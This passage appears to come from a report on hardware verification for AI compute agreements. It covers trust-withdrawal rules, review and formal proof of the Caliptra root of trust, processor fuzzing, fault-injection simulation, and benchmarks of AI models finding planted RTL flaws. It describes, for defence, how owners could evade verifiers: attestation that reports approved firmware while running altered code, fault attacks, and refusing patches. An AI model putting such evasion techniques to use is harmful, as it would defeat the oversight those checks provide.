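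These percentages are averages over all violations. An owner who has found the shared flaw can use it every time, so the affected layers may catch none of that owner's violations. Baker and colleagues add that a violator will look for the least protected route. Two excellent ways of monitoring known data centres would not help if nobody was looking for secret ones.

### Rules for withdrawing trust

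When a serious flaw becomes public, governments will disagree about what to do unless they have agreed on a response beforehand. A flaw in a chip model is not evidence that any particular owner has cheated. Kimpson similarly argues that power alarms should lead to an investigation, as an anomaly does under nuclear safeguards. An agreement could therefore separate the decision about whether to keep trusting a chip's reports from the decision about whether to let the chip keep running.

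Manufacturers know their chips best, but they have a commercial reason to play down flaws. When Shen and Qin reported that Milan's fuses could reveal its root seed, AMD replied that no action was necessary. A rival government might exaggerate a flaw to shut down a competitor's data centres. One compromise would be to let any party briefly suspend trust in a chip model. A joint technical panel would then try the attack on randomly chosen chips and confirm or cancel the suspension.

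The panel would need to learn of flaws early. For both AMD's microcode flaw and MilanLaunchy, about four months passed between the researchers' report and public disclosure. Such delays give manufacturers time to prepare a fix. But Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as using thousands of chips over several months, so an owner who knew of the flaw could finish a prohibited project before the verifier learned of it. Manufacturers could be required to tell the panel immediately which chip model is affected and which of its statements are no longer reliable, without explaining how the attack works. The verifier could then increase its other checks.

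The agreement could also set deadlines for owners. Those below are invented, and negotiators might choose very different ones.

| Time after the panel's decision | What the owner must do |
|---|---|
| 1 day | Preserve all work records and list the affected chips and their locations |
| 7 days | Accept more inspections and more re-running of samples, including past work |
| 30 days | Install any update that blocks the attack, with inspectors present |
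| 90 days | Restrict or switch off chips that the verifier still cannot check |

Past work matters because the owner may have known about the flaw long before the panel did. Inspectors need to be present for the update because a chip with a leaked root seed can falsely report installing it.

Restricting what a chip can be used for may be enough. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, for example by giving 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The group could still run models that answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. This limit depends on cables and network equipment that inspectors can check, so a flaw in the GPU would not remove it.

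Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe the last resort, which is to power off hardware that nobody can verify and keep checking that it stays off. They expect this to work because their scheme would gather AI chips into monitored buildings, where the power can be cut at a single point. Shutting down chips would be expensive, and owners would resist any finding against their chips if they had to bear the whole loss. The parties could reduce that resistance by agreeing in advance how manufacturers, owners and governments would share the cost.

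## Finding flaws before fabrication by review and proof

A permanent flaw is cheapest to fix before tape-out, when the repair is still an edit to a file. Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a hardware language such as SystemVerilog. This description, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, specifies which values the chip stores and how each one changes at every clock tick. Software then turns the RTL into logic gates and a layout. The boot ROM's code is an ordinary program. After tape-out, correcting either the circuits or the boot ROM code requires a new stepping.

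Outsiders can follow this work on Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-centre chips, because its RTL, ROM code, threat model and security advisories are public. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells design-checking tools, counted more than 300,000 lines of RTL in over 700 files. In *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) puts the complete design at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. At roughly four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, less than 0.01% of the number in an H100. Its small size makes review possible, but 300,000 lines are still far too many for one person to check by reading.

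### Deciding what to protect

A security review starts with a list of assets, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) defines as secrets or abilities that someone has a duty to protect. One such ability is switching on debugging. For each asset, Caliptra's threat model lists the property to protect, the attacker's skill, the route of attack and the countermeasure. For example, the seed of the chip's unique secret must stay confidential and unaltered, even against an expert. An attacker could analyse the fuses under a microscope, and the countermeasure is to shield them.

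The list must also cover changes of state. CHIPS Alliance requires whoever is responsible for an asset to remove, disable or protect it before the chip leaves its secure mode or passes to a new owner. Designers can easily miss a flaw in these transitions, because the chip may be safe both before and after them.

The attackers that reviewers assume determine which flaws they look for. If reviewers trust the rest of the chip, they will ignore flaws that only another component could exploit. Caliptra's threat model includes attacks from other components on the same chip, and the two most important ROM flaws in its history can be exploited only through such an attack.

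### Comparing the design with known mistakes

Reviewers can then check the design against MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of mistake. Bryant, at Intel, matched five flaws in AMD processors to CWE entries.

| Flaw | What went wrong | CWE entry |
|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Host software could alter the table that guards virtual machines' memory while the chip was setting it up | 284, improper access control |
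| RDSEED | A random-number instruction returned zeros but reported success | 333, improper handling of insufficient randomness |
| SinkClose | An attacker could change a memory setting after the firmware had locked that memory | 20, improper input validation |
| EntrySign | The microcode check relied on a published example key | 321, 327 and 347, on keys, algorithms and signature checks |
| StackWarp | The host could shift the place where a protected virtual machine keeps its working data | 1264, control and data out of step |

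The catalogue is useful as a list of questions for reviewers. For RMPocalypse, the right question would have been who can write to the table before its protection is on. But some entries are much broader than others. Entry 20, improper input validation, covers both SinkClose and a 2026 flaw in Caliptra's boot ROM, which have little else in common. A reviewer told to look for this kind of flaw would still have to find the one input that matters.

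Tools can apply some of these checks automatically. Caspia ran its own tool on Caliptra and announced 10 critical items and more than 50 high-priority findings. The one rule it described concerns the codes for a controller's states. If "locked" is 00 and "unlocked" is 01, a fault that flips a single bit can unlock the controller. If the codes are 0110 and 1001 instead, the fault would have to flip all four bits. Caspia made the announcement to promote the tool and did not show that the Caliptra project had confirmed any of the findings, so they are better treated as possible flaws.

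### NCC Group's review of Caliptra

In August and September 2023, Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to review Caliptra version 0.9, according to its *Public Report* (NCC Group, 2023). The review was part of SAFE, a programme in which approved companies examine data-centre hardware and firmware. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the boot ROM and the firmware that follows it, according to *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023). They consulted the RTL when needed, but it was not formally in scope.

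They reported 26 findings, none critical and two high-risk. Seven were in the boot ROM.

| Finding in the boot ROM | Risk |
|---|---|
| Another component could take over a hashing circuit that the ROM believed it controlled | High |
| The ROM gave up control of that circuit too early | Medium |
| The compiler could delete instructions meant to wipe memory | Low |
| A log entry could spill into the neighbouring log | Low |
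| Some important functions, including part of the rollback check, lacked protection against fault injection | Low |
| The ROM did not wipe some memory after an error | Informational |
| The ROM's test of its own contents skipped a section that was then unused | Informational |

The high-risk flaw arose because the ROM shared the hashing circuit with the rest of the chip. A lock was meant to keep other components out, but the ROM checked it in two steps, and the lock's owner could change between them. The ROM could then receive the hash of legitimate firmware while preparing to run something else. Kisliakov and colleagues warned that a code fix might be impossible as long as the ROM had to read two separate registers. The Caliptra team instead made the ROM use another hashing circuit, which only Caliptra can reach. The team could not have changed the ROM or the lock on a finished chip.

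The log error arose because the ROM checked only that the next entry would start inside the log. In the reviewers' example, the log holds 1,024 bytes and each entry takes 60, so seventeen entries fill 1,020 bytes. An eighteenth passes the check, but its last 56 bytes go into the adjacent log.

By 13 October the team had fixed all seven ROM findings, and NCC Group had checked the fixes and found another weakness in the process. The ROM repeated certain checks to defend against fault injection, but the second check always came a fixed number of clock ticks after the first. An attacker who could disturb the first check could therefore time another fault to disturb the second. In the calculation for MediaTek's phone chip, repeating a check greatly lengthened the attack, but that calculation assumed that the two faults were independent.

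The 2023 review of Caliptra took thirty person-days, which was not enough to cover everything. Kisliakov and colleagues wrote that their search for functions that needed fault protection was incomplete, and compared adding this protection by hand to "playing whack-a-mole". After they delivered the first draft, Google proposed protecting two more functions. A review also applies only to the version reviewed, so this one could not find mistakes in the Subsystem, a larger Caliptra design that CHIPS Alliance added in 2025.

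When projects share a component, each review of it benefits all of them, but a mistake in it spreads to them too. Developers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for Caliptra, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), which also announced that Chromebooks with the first OpenTitan chips were on sale.

### Proving a rule for every input

Reviewers and testers can examine only some of the situations a chip may meet. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a rule holds in all of them, as far as the model of the chip describes them. Take this rule: while the chip is in production mode, no bus master except the boot ROM can write the key fuses. A bus master is a component that can start a read or write on the chip's internal wiring, and here "the boot ROM" means the processor while it runs that code. In SystemVerilog, with invented signal names, the rule becomes an assertion:

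```
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  (production_mode && key_fuse_write) |-> (bus_master == BOOT_ROM));
```

The first line applies the rule at every clock tick. The arrow means "implies", so if the chip is in production mode and something is writing the key fuses, it must be the boot ROM.

A program called a model checker then searches for a way to break the rule. Starting from the chip's initial state, it works out every state the chip could reach after one tick, given any input, then every state after two, and so on. Suppose a chip stores two settings: whether it is in production mode, and whether the factory's test equipment may write the key fuses. The equipment can request permission before production mode begins, and the chip refuses all later requests. The model checker still finds a counterexample.

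| Tick | Event | Production mode? | May the test equipment write key fuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The chip starts | No | No |
| 1 | The equipment requests permission | No | Yes |
| 2 | The factory turns on production mode | Yes | Yes |

The designers blocked new requests but forgot to cancel a permission already granted. If the chip cancels that permission when it enters production mode, only three of the four combinations can occur, and the rule holds in all three. Once the checker finds no new states, it has proved the rule for input sequences of any length.

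Real designs have far more than four states, because every stored bit doubles the number. Caliptra's 384-bit hash of the manufacturer's keys alone can take 2³⁸⁴ values, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. Model checkers use formulas that each describe a huge set of states, so they don't have to list states one by one. On a large design, though, the formulas can outgrow the computer's memory or take too long to solve.

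One compromise is to check only a limited number of ticks from the start. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra boots in under 200 milliseconds at 400 million ticks a second, so booting takes up to 80 million ticks. Checking the first 500 would cover about 0.0006% of that. Another method, induction, proves that if the rule holds at any tick, it must hold at the next. Together with a check of the initial state, this covers every tick without stepping through them all, though engineers often have to find extra rules to make the proof work.

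Engineers also divide a chip into blocks and verify each one using assumptions about its neighbours. This makes verification manageable, but a proof can pass even if one of its assumptions is false in the finished chip.

Bryankel writes that independent firms carry out formal verification on Caliptra and that each release includes published validation results. Bryankel lists this work alongside checks on clocks, resets and the conversion to gates, which suggests that it mainly covers the circuits rather than the ROM code. Bryant says that Intel also uses formal verification on access controls, including when the power state changes.

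### Following a secret through the circuit

Information-flow tracking checks whether a secret key can influence an output at all. A rule about who can read the key register is narrower because it doesn't cover copies of the key. For example, a circuit might leave part of the key in a buffer that debugging tools can read without reading the register.

One way to test this is to compare two copies of the design that receive the same public input *x* but hold different secrets, *k*₁ and *k*₂. The secret stays hidden if

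output(*x*, *k*₁) = output(*x*, *k*₂)

for every *x*, *k*₁ and *k*₂. A model checker can search for a case where the outputs differ. If the comparison includes the tick at which each output appears, it also catches leaks through timing. Kisliakov and colleagues found such a leak in Caliptra's firmware, where response times could expose the handles that control access to its attestation records.

A method that needs less computation labels each secret bit and tracks the label through the gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so if one input is a secret bit and the other is a public 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is, and nothing leaks. A simple tracker would still label the output as secret, raising a false alarm. A more precise tracker takes the public value into account, but needs more computation.

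Some information flows are intentional. Ciphertext depends on the key and the data, so engineers have to tell the tool that encrypted output may leave the chip. That exemption can hide a weakness. For example, a tool that treated all ciphertext as safe would have accepted the memory encryption in Intel's server processors, even though its repeated ciphertexts let researchers recover attestation keys.

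The same method can protect code from tampering if engineers instead ask whether an untrusted component can influence what the processor runs. Because all firmware comes from outside, they also need an exemption here for firmware that has passed the signature check. They must then make sure the processor runs the same copy that passed.

### Proving boot code

Boot ROM code is software, so tools for proving things about software also apply to it. Caliptra's developers wrote its boot ROM code in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects most code that could read or write the wrong memory. The compiler catches many errors like the USB mistake in Nvidia's Tegra X1 before anyone runs the program. Programmers can turn off some of its checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which low-level code often needs to control hardware. Caliptra had hundreds of these blocks, too many for Kisliakov and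 colleagues to read them all. The only memory corruption they found, the log error, was in one of them.

Full proofs go further but have taken years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published in October 2026, suggests that the effort required is falling fast. In a project with the company Theorem, the AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. People still have to decide whether the proved statement is the one they need, as they do when AI drafts assertions or test plans for hardware.

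One of those proofs concerns a library for RISC-V chips, the family that includes Caliptra's processor. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library, which run only one sequence of instructions, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a guarantee would be valuable for a boot ROM's recovery mode. However, it would not cover Caliptra's high-risk flaw of 2023, in which a second component interfered between two of the ROM's steps and no memory error was involved.

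To rule out such flaws, engineers would have to prove that the processor runs only code whose hash the ROM has checked, even if other components can write to shared memory at any moment. A ROM can meet this requirement if it copies the firmware into private memory and then checks it there, but not if it checks the firmware in shared memory before copying it.

### What a proof leaves out

Engineers can prove only that a chip follows the rules they write down. In the key-fuse example, a chip could satisfy the assertion and still let anyone read the fuses, because the assertion covers only writing to them. Sometimes engineers leave out a rule on purpose. Intel knew that its server memory encryption would not detect replayed data, so engineers could have proved that the circuit matched its specification despite this weakness.

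Review and proof can also miss attacks that use physical effects, because RTL describes only ones and zeros that change on the clock, not voltages, laser pulses or leaking charge. If a model assumes that antifuse memory always returns the right value, a model checker will never find Aedan Cullen's attack on the RP2350, which depended on the memory returning a wrong one. Engineers can add a fault to the model, for example by letting any one bit flip at any time, but they have to think of the fault first, and each addition makes the search larger.

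The manufactured chip may also differ from the verified design. CHIPS Alliance leaves physical countermeasures, analogue circuits and integration at the factory to the companies that use Caliptra, so a proof about Caliptra alone cannot cover their choices.

### The boot ROM flaw in Caliptra 2.1

In August 2026 the Caliptra project disclosed a flaw of the same general type as the one NCC Group had found three years earlier. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, places the newer flaw in the boot ROM's procedure for updating firmware without a full restart.

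During such an update, the new firmware waits in a staging area in memory outside Caliptra. The ROM checks it there and then loads it into Caliptra's own instruction memory. The chip's wiring sets where the staging area should be, but the ROM accepted a different address without comparing the two. The firmware could therefore be in memory that another component could still change after the check. If it did, Caliptra would run the altered version, but its attestation would still report the hash of the approved one.

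To exploit the flaw, an attacker must control the firmware of a companion microcontroller, which runs code specific to each chip, and that microcontroller must have access to unprotected memory that Caliptra can also reach. The project scored the flaw at 5.6 out of 10, largely because of these conditions. The score does not reflect the flaw's possible effect on a verifier, who relies on the reported hash to learn what the chip is running.

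Two months earlier, the project had disclosed a flaw that Nvidia's offensive security team found in Caliptra's updatable firmware. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) describes the flaw.

| | CVE-2026-11835 | CVE-2026-5818 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Boot ROM | Updatable firmware |
| Mistake | Did not check a memory address | Misread the result of a function |
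| Effect | Caliptra can run altered firmware and report the approved version | The companion microcontroller can receive firmware that Caliptra has not properly verified |
| Severity | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Affected versions | ROM 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 | Firmware 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0 |
| Repair | A corrected ROM, in new chips only | Firmware 2.0.2 or 2.1.1 |

The firmware flaw has the higher score, but owners can remove it with an update. That flaw may also have given attackers the control over the microcontroller that the ROM flaw requires, so the same update would make the ROM flaw harder to exploit. But a hostile owner could decline the update or try to undo it.

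A verifier can require newer firmware but not a newer ROM. CHIPS Alliance numbers the hardware design, ROM and firmware separately, and gives security version numbers only to the firmware. To avoid the faulty ROM, a verifier would have to learn from manufacturers which chips contain it and refuse those models.

No public record identifies a manufactured chip with the faulty ROM, and the National Vulnerability Database entry names no product. Axiado, which makes control chips for servers, advertises Caliptra 1.0 as an option, but the flaw does not affect that version. AMD, Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra but have not published which ROM version each of their chips has.

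The dates leave little time for affected chips to have reached customers. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the 2.1 hardware design in October 2025. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists affected snapshots of the code from 7 February to 19 March 2026. The project reserved a number for the flaw on 9 June, so it knew of the problem by then. A company that taped out a chip in the meantime could have built the flaw in permanently, but a large processor usually takes many months to go from tape-out to sale. The flaw is therefore most likely to affect early or unreleased chips, whose makers may have been able to replace the ROM before selling any.

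The records also differ on which version is safe. OSV lists 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the fixed one. Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists 2.1.2 as unaffected, which matches the project's own description of the flaw. A chipmaker that relied on the wrong entry could send the faulty ROM to the factory, and a later update could not fix it as it could ordinary software.

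A second ROM flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-11836*, affects versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 as well as 2.1.0 and 2.1.1, so it may be in more chips than the first. It can let permission to debug one chip apply to others that share the same unlocking key. The project considers the impact small because anyone who holds that key could already unlock all of those chips.

### Intel's count and the flaws nobody found

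It is hard to estimate how many flaws remain after all this work. Bryant reports that Intel mitigated 21 hardware vulnerabilities in 2024, all found by its own researchers. Of the outside reports that qualified for Intel's bug bounty that year, 84% concerned software and the rest firmware.

These figures show that people with access to the design find hardware flaws that outsiders do not, but they are much weaker evidence of how safe the chips are. Bryant does not state how many of the 21 Intel caught before fabrication, and any it found later had escaped the earlier reviews. Outsiders may have reported none because few were left, or because they cannot read the RTL.

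Bryant's comparison with AMD is also uneven. For Intel products released since early 2023, Bryant counts one hardware flaw that outsiders found and that required an update to an existing mitigation. For AMD over the same period, Bryant counts 10 flaws that outsiders found and AMD disclosed, whether or not they required such an update. A flaw that Intel decided not to mitigate would not appear in the Intel count. For example, Intel places physical attacks on memory outside its threat model, so the theft of attestation keys from its recent server processors does not change the claim that nobody outside the company has broken confidential computing on its latest platforms.

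Reviewers could better estimate how many flaws remain by giving the same design to two teams that work separately. If the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including 10 of the first team's 20, then the second team found half of the flaws known from the first. If it also found about half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. This estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for both teams to find, which may well be true of a race between two components or an effect missing from the RTL.

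## Finding flaws before fabrication by simulation and attack testing

Engineers can also simulate a chip's design before the chip is made. A simulator is a program that reads the RTL code and computes the value of every signal at each clock tick. Engineers can use it to start the boot ROM, feed it firmware and watch the result. A simulation covers only the inputs somebody tries, but it can handle designs too large for model checking.

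### The gap in speed

In a finished chip, millions of transistors switch at the same time. A simulator has to calculate their effects largely one after another, so it slows down as designs grow. Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues (2025), in *RISCover*, measured simulation speed for two processors from T-Head, an Alibaba subsidiary. Both use RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor understands. On one core of a server, the researchers simulated 110 test instructions a second for the C906 and 26 for the more complex C910. A finished chip can run a billion instructions in about a second. Simulating that many would take 105 days for the C906 and over a year for the C910.

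When the researchers tested a real C906, they ran about 18,000 test instructions a second, 165 times as many as in simulation. The actual difference in speed is even larger, because most of the test time on the chip went to sending each three-instruction snippet over a network and collecting the result before sending the next.

Emulation is a compromise between the two. Engineers load the design onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic they can rewire, so the parts of the design work simultaneously again. The table uses Caliptra as an example, which takes up to 80 million ticks to boot. Its simulation and emulation speeds are round numbers chosen for illustration.

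| Method | Ticks per second | Time to boot Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1,000 | 22 hours |
| Emulation on an FPGA | 10 million | 8 seconds |
| Finished chip | 400 million | 0.2 seconds |

Engineers can see every signal in a simulator but only a selection on an FPGA. They therefore tend to simulate single blocks and emulate whole chips running real firmware.

### Why rare sequences go untested

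Speed alone would not solve the problem, because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly for any computer to run them all. Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 52 hardware testing tools, give the example of four independent switches inside a circuit. Over ten ticks, the switches have 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, about a trillion. Trying them all at a million a second would take nearly 13 days. Yet a test that turns all four switches on and then off scores 100% on a common measure of coverage, which counts only whether each switch has changed in both directions.

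XiangShan, an open RISC-V processor design, has a flaw that appears only when two events coincide. The processor should raise an interrupt when one of its performance counters overflows, but the circuit sends the request for exactly one clock tick. If software writes to the interrupt register during that tick, the write takes priority and the interrupt is lost. In *VSpector*, Jia, You and colleagues (2026) found this flaw by having an AI model compare the design with the written RISC-V specification.

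Chip companies mostly look for rare cases with constrained-random testing. Engineers write rules that define valid inputs, and a program generates random inputs that follow them. For an OpenTitan block that controls who may access which addresses, the generator picks 98% of its addresses in or near a chosen range, because mistakes are likely at the range's edges. Engineers then check which combinations the tests missed and adjust the rules by hand.

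### Fuzzing a processor

Hardware fuzzing automates that last step. Most processor fuzzers work roughly like this:

1. The fuzzer starts with a collection of short programs.
2. It picks one and changes it, for example by swapping instructions or altering their inputs.
3. It runs the new program on the simulated design and on a reference model, a simpler program that imitates how a correct processor should behave.
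4. It compares the registers and memory of the two. Any difference may be a bug in the design, though it may also be a bug in the reference model.
5. If the program put the design into a state that no earlier program had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes.
6. It returns to step 2 until time runs out.

Keeping programs that reach new states helps the fuzzer build up long sequences in stages, but new states are only a rough guide to where the bugs are. Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Encarsia* by planting bugs in three open processors and running recent fuzzers on them. The fuzzers failed to reach large parts of the designs, and often missed bugs or raised false alarms. Abarajithan and colleagues point out that two of these fuzzers found the same planted bugs whether or not they used coverage to guide the search. Changing the starting programs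 did change which bugs they found. *SimFuzz* (2026), which describes a newer fuzzer, also criticises earlier tools for relying too heavily on coverage.

The reference model also limits what a fuzzer can find. Two widely used models lack working performance counters, which the RISC-V specification allows, so comparing XiangShan against them cannot reveal that it has lost an interrupt. Most reference models also don't cover timing, and a processor can leak secrets through its timing even when it computes every answer correctly.

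Recent results vary widely. *GoldenFuzz* (2025) describes a fuzzer that learns to generate programs on the reference model before moving to the slower simulated design. The fuzzer found five new vulnerabilities in open processors, four of them with severity scores above 7 out of 10. Jia and colleagues ran another leading fuzzer, DiveFuzz, for 24 hours on each of the two designs they had checked with AI.

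| Tool | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GoldenFuzz | Three open designs (Rocket, BOOM and CVA6) and a commercial one | 5 new vulnerabilities in the open designs, 2 in the commercial one |
| DiveFuzz | CVA6 and XiangShan | 6 bugs, none new |
| VSpector (AI and specification) | The same versions of CVA6 and XiangShan | 73 bugs, 42 new |
| RISCover | 8 finished processors | 4 new vulnerabilities |

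These counts don't show which tool is best. Many of VSpector's bugs have no obvious security impact, while the GoldenFuzz and RISCover rows count only vulnerabilities. DiveFuzz might have found more than six bugs with more time, and VSpector had missed four of those six. New bugs also become harder to find as a design matures.

Few researchers have compared fuzzing with the constrained-random testing that companies already use. Abarajithan and colleagues describe one such comparison, on the network that connects the parts of a chip. Constrained-random testing covered an easy target sooner, but fuzzing covered harder targets that constrained-random testing never reached in the time allowed. They think industry is still at an early stage of adopting fuzzing, partly because each new design needs its own test set-up.

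### GhostWrite, a flaw found by comparing finished chips

RISCover runs the same instructions on several manufacturers' finished chips and reports any chip whose results differ from the majority, so it needs neither RTL nor a reference model. In 2024, its developers at the CISPA research centre in Germany used an early version to find GhostWrite, a flaw in T-Head's C910 and C920 processors.

The flaw is in the vector extension, the part of the processor that handles many numbers at once. Programs normally use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones while checking that the program may use that memory. On the C910, a few faulty store instructions treat the address as physical and skip the check. Any program can therefore overwrite any memory, including that of the operating system and the firmware. Thomas and colleagues noticed the flaw because the C906 rejected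 an instruction that the C910 accepted. Their tool found this difference in less than a second.

T-Head had published RTL for the C910, but without the vector extension, so nobody outside the company could have found GhostWrite by simulating the published design. The researchers ran Cascade, a leading fuzzer for simulated designs, on the published C906 and C910 RTL for 14 days with 64 server cores and found only minor errors. Published RTL is therefore weak evidence about a chip unless someone can confirm that the factory built the chip from it.

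Intel and AMD could have tried to block such instructions with microcode, but these RISC-V processors have no equivalent. The only remedy is to switch the vector extension off, which Linux has done since version 6.14. According to Tom's Hardware's *GhostWrite vulnerability exploits architectural bug in RISC-V CPU to gain root access*, that disables about half of the processor's instructions and adds up to 77% overhead. Switching the extension off protects a cloud company from its customers, but an owner who wants to deceive a verifier can switch it back on. The researchers also found a way for any program to freeze the C906, and Michely (2024) reported no workable mitigation for this in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*.

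A manufacturer could run the same comparison on its first samples, before mass production, when fixing a flaw would require a new stepping but not a recall. Such tests can also be made more efficient. *SoK* (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that search finished processors for undocumented instructions. One tool tried 937 million instructions to find about 4 million undocumented ones. A later tool found the same number in 242 million tries by identifying variations it could skip.

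### Flipping bits in a simulated security check

Fuzzers look for inputs that a working circuit handles wrongly, whereas fault injection makes the circuit itself briefly malfunction. Engineers can test for this in simulation by giving the boot ROM a forged firmware image, which it should reject, and flipping one stored bit at one clock tick while the ROM checks the signature. They repeat the run for every bit at every tick and count the flips that let the forged image pass. Each of these flips shows a place that needs protection.

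Suppose that 2,000 stored bits could affect the check and that it lasts 5,000 ticks. Flipping each bit at each tick, one flip per run, would take 10 million runs. At 1,000 simulated ticks a second, each run takes about five seconds, so 1,000 server cores would finish in 14 hours. Testing every pair of flips would take about 5 × 10¹³ runs, which is too many to be practical, so engineers have to choose the pairs that matter or use mathematical methods that cover many pairs at once.

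The count also tests whether countermeasures work. Repeating a signature check should prevent any single flip from succeeding, but if both checks read the same stored result, one flip in that result defeats both, and the simulation will show this.

Encoded states can fail in a similar way. If a chip stores 0110 for "locked" and 1001 for "unlocked", an attacker must flip all four bits to unlock it, provided the circuit unlocks only at 1001. If the designer wrote the rule as "unlock unless the value is 0110", the other 15 values all unlock the chip, so flipping any single bit is enough. Both designs use the same codes, so a reviewer who checked only the codes would miss the flaw.

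Engineers need to run these tests on the final logic gates as well as on the RTL, because the software that turns RTL into gates removes logic that appears redundant, such as a second copy of a check. In *SYNFI*, Nasahl and colleagues (2022) therefore analysed OpenTitan's circuits after this conversion, using a mathematical method instead of separate test runs. They found weaknesses in an encryption block that lacked fault protection, designed countermeasures, tested the block again and contributed the changes to OpenTitan.

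A simulation can show that a bit flip would be dangerous, but not how easily an attacker could cause it. That depends on the layout of the finished chip, the equipment and the attacker's timing. A laser pulse may flip several neighbouring bits, and a voltage drop may delay signals across the chip. Simulation could have shown that a fault in the address check of MediaTek's phone chip was dangerous, but only tests on the real chip could show how often a pulse would cause one. Some faults, such as the outdated antifuse reading on the RP2350, are not bit flips.

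### Contests with planted flaws

The share of flaws a method finds is hard to measure because nobody knows how many a real design contains. Planting known flaws solves this problem, and Hack@DAC and its sister contests, now called HackTheSilicon, have done so since 2018. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the organisers, reports 15 contests with more than 1,600 participants. The organisers work with Intel and Synopsys to add flaws modelled on real ones to an open chip design such as OpenTitan. Teams get the altered RTL and commercial design tools, and must locate each flaw, explain its effect and show how someone could exploit it.

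The contests also led researchers to test the verification tools. In *HardFails*, Dessouky and colleagues (2019) planted realistic flaws in RISC-V designs and found that the verification methods of the time missed whole classes of them, including some that span several modules.

AI models now do well at this task, though it is less clear why. Rostami and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the designs from three 2025 contests, which contained 50 flaws. The models found 75% to 83% of them, depending on what else they could consult. But the flaws were planted in OpenTitan, whose original code is public, so a model can find one by spotting what has changed, without understanding why it is dangerous. A manufacturer looking for its own mistakes has no clean version to compare with.

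The researchers then rewrote the code around the flaws so that it looked different but worked the same way. The table shows the results when models could search the original project and a catalogue of weaknesses. The numbers of flaws and reports are calculated from the published percentages.

| Code given to the models | Share of flaws found | Share of reports that were right | For 50 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
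| As in the contest | 77% | 69% | 39 found in about 56 reports |
| Fully rewritten | 49% | 15% | 24 found in about 160 reports |

Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models mainly compare code instead of reasoning about security. The large number of false alarms supports this conclusion, since the models evidently treated harmless changes as suspicious. However, the models still found half of the flaws in the rewritten code, even though some of the changes were meant to mislead them.

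Conventional verification tools can help filter out an AI's false alarms. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes a method in which a language model picks out suspicious code and writes a rule that the circuit should obey. The tools then test the rule, so engineers only need to review the candidates that the tools don't rule out.

### What current AI models find

AI can also plan and run the tests. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, a survey that Hasan, Hasan and colleagues presented in April 2026, includes a trial on NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The trial covered the module that receives configuration requests and passes them on to the rest of the accelerator. An automated AI workflow listed what needed protection, described how an attacker might misuse the module, and wrote tests. In simulation, the module forwarded 30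 of 31 requests without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request went to an unused address that the test did not monitor.

NVDLA may still be secure, because the surrounding chip may block untrusted senders from reaching the module. Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the module. The trial shows that AI can carry out a security test from start to finish, but it doesn't show what share of flaws AI would find.

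The best recent evidence on that comes from Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SecRTL-Bench*, published in November. They used AI to plant 413 flaws in blocks from eight open projects, including Caliptra and OpenTitan. For each flaw, a simulation confirmed that it broke a security rule. Nine models then had to detect the flaws, find the faulty lines and repair them. These are the results for four of the models, with access to a catalogue of weaknesses:

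| Model | Detection rate | Accuracy in locating the faulty lines | Flaws repaired | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74% | 51% | 71% | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 37% | 63% | 51 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 36% | 61% | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 5% | 26% | 20 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest detection rate of the nine models but was poor at locating the flaws. An engineer who is correctly told that several thousand lines of code contain a flaw still has most of the work to do. Finding flaws is harder for these models than fixing them. When Peng and colleagues gave the models each flaw's location and type, Gemini repaired 98% of the flaws.

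The models could do worse on real flaws, because four fifths of the planted flaws changed a single line, whereas the most serious flaws in Caliptra's boot ROM arose from how components interacted. The models may also remember the original code, as in the contests. But they could do better too, because each model worked through a fixed procedure, and a company could give it more time and better tools.

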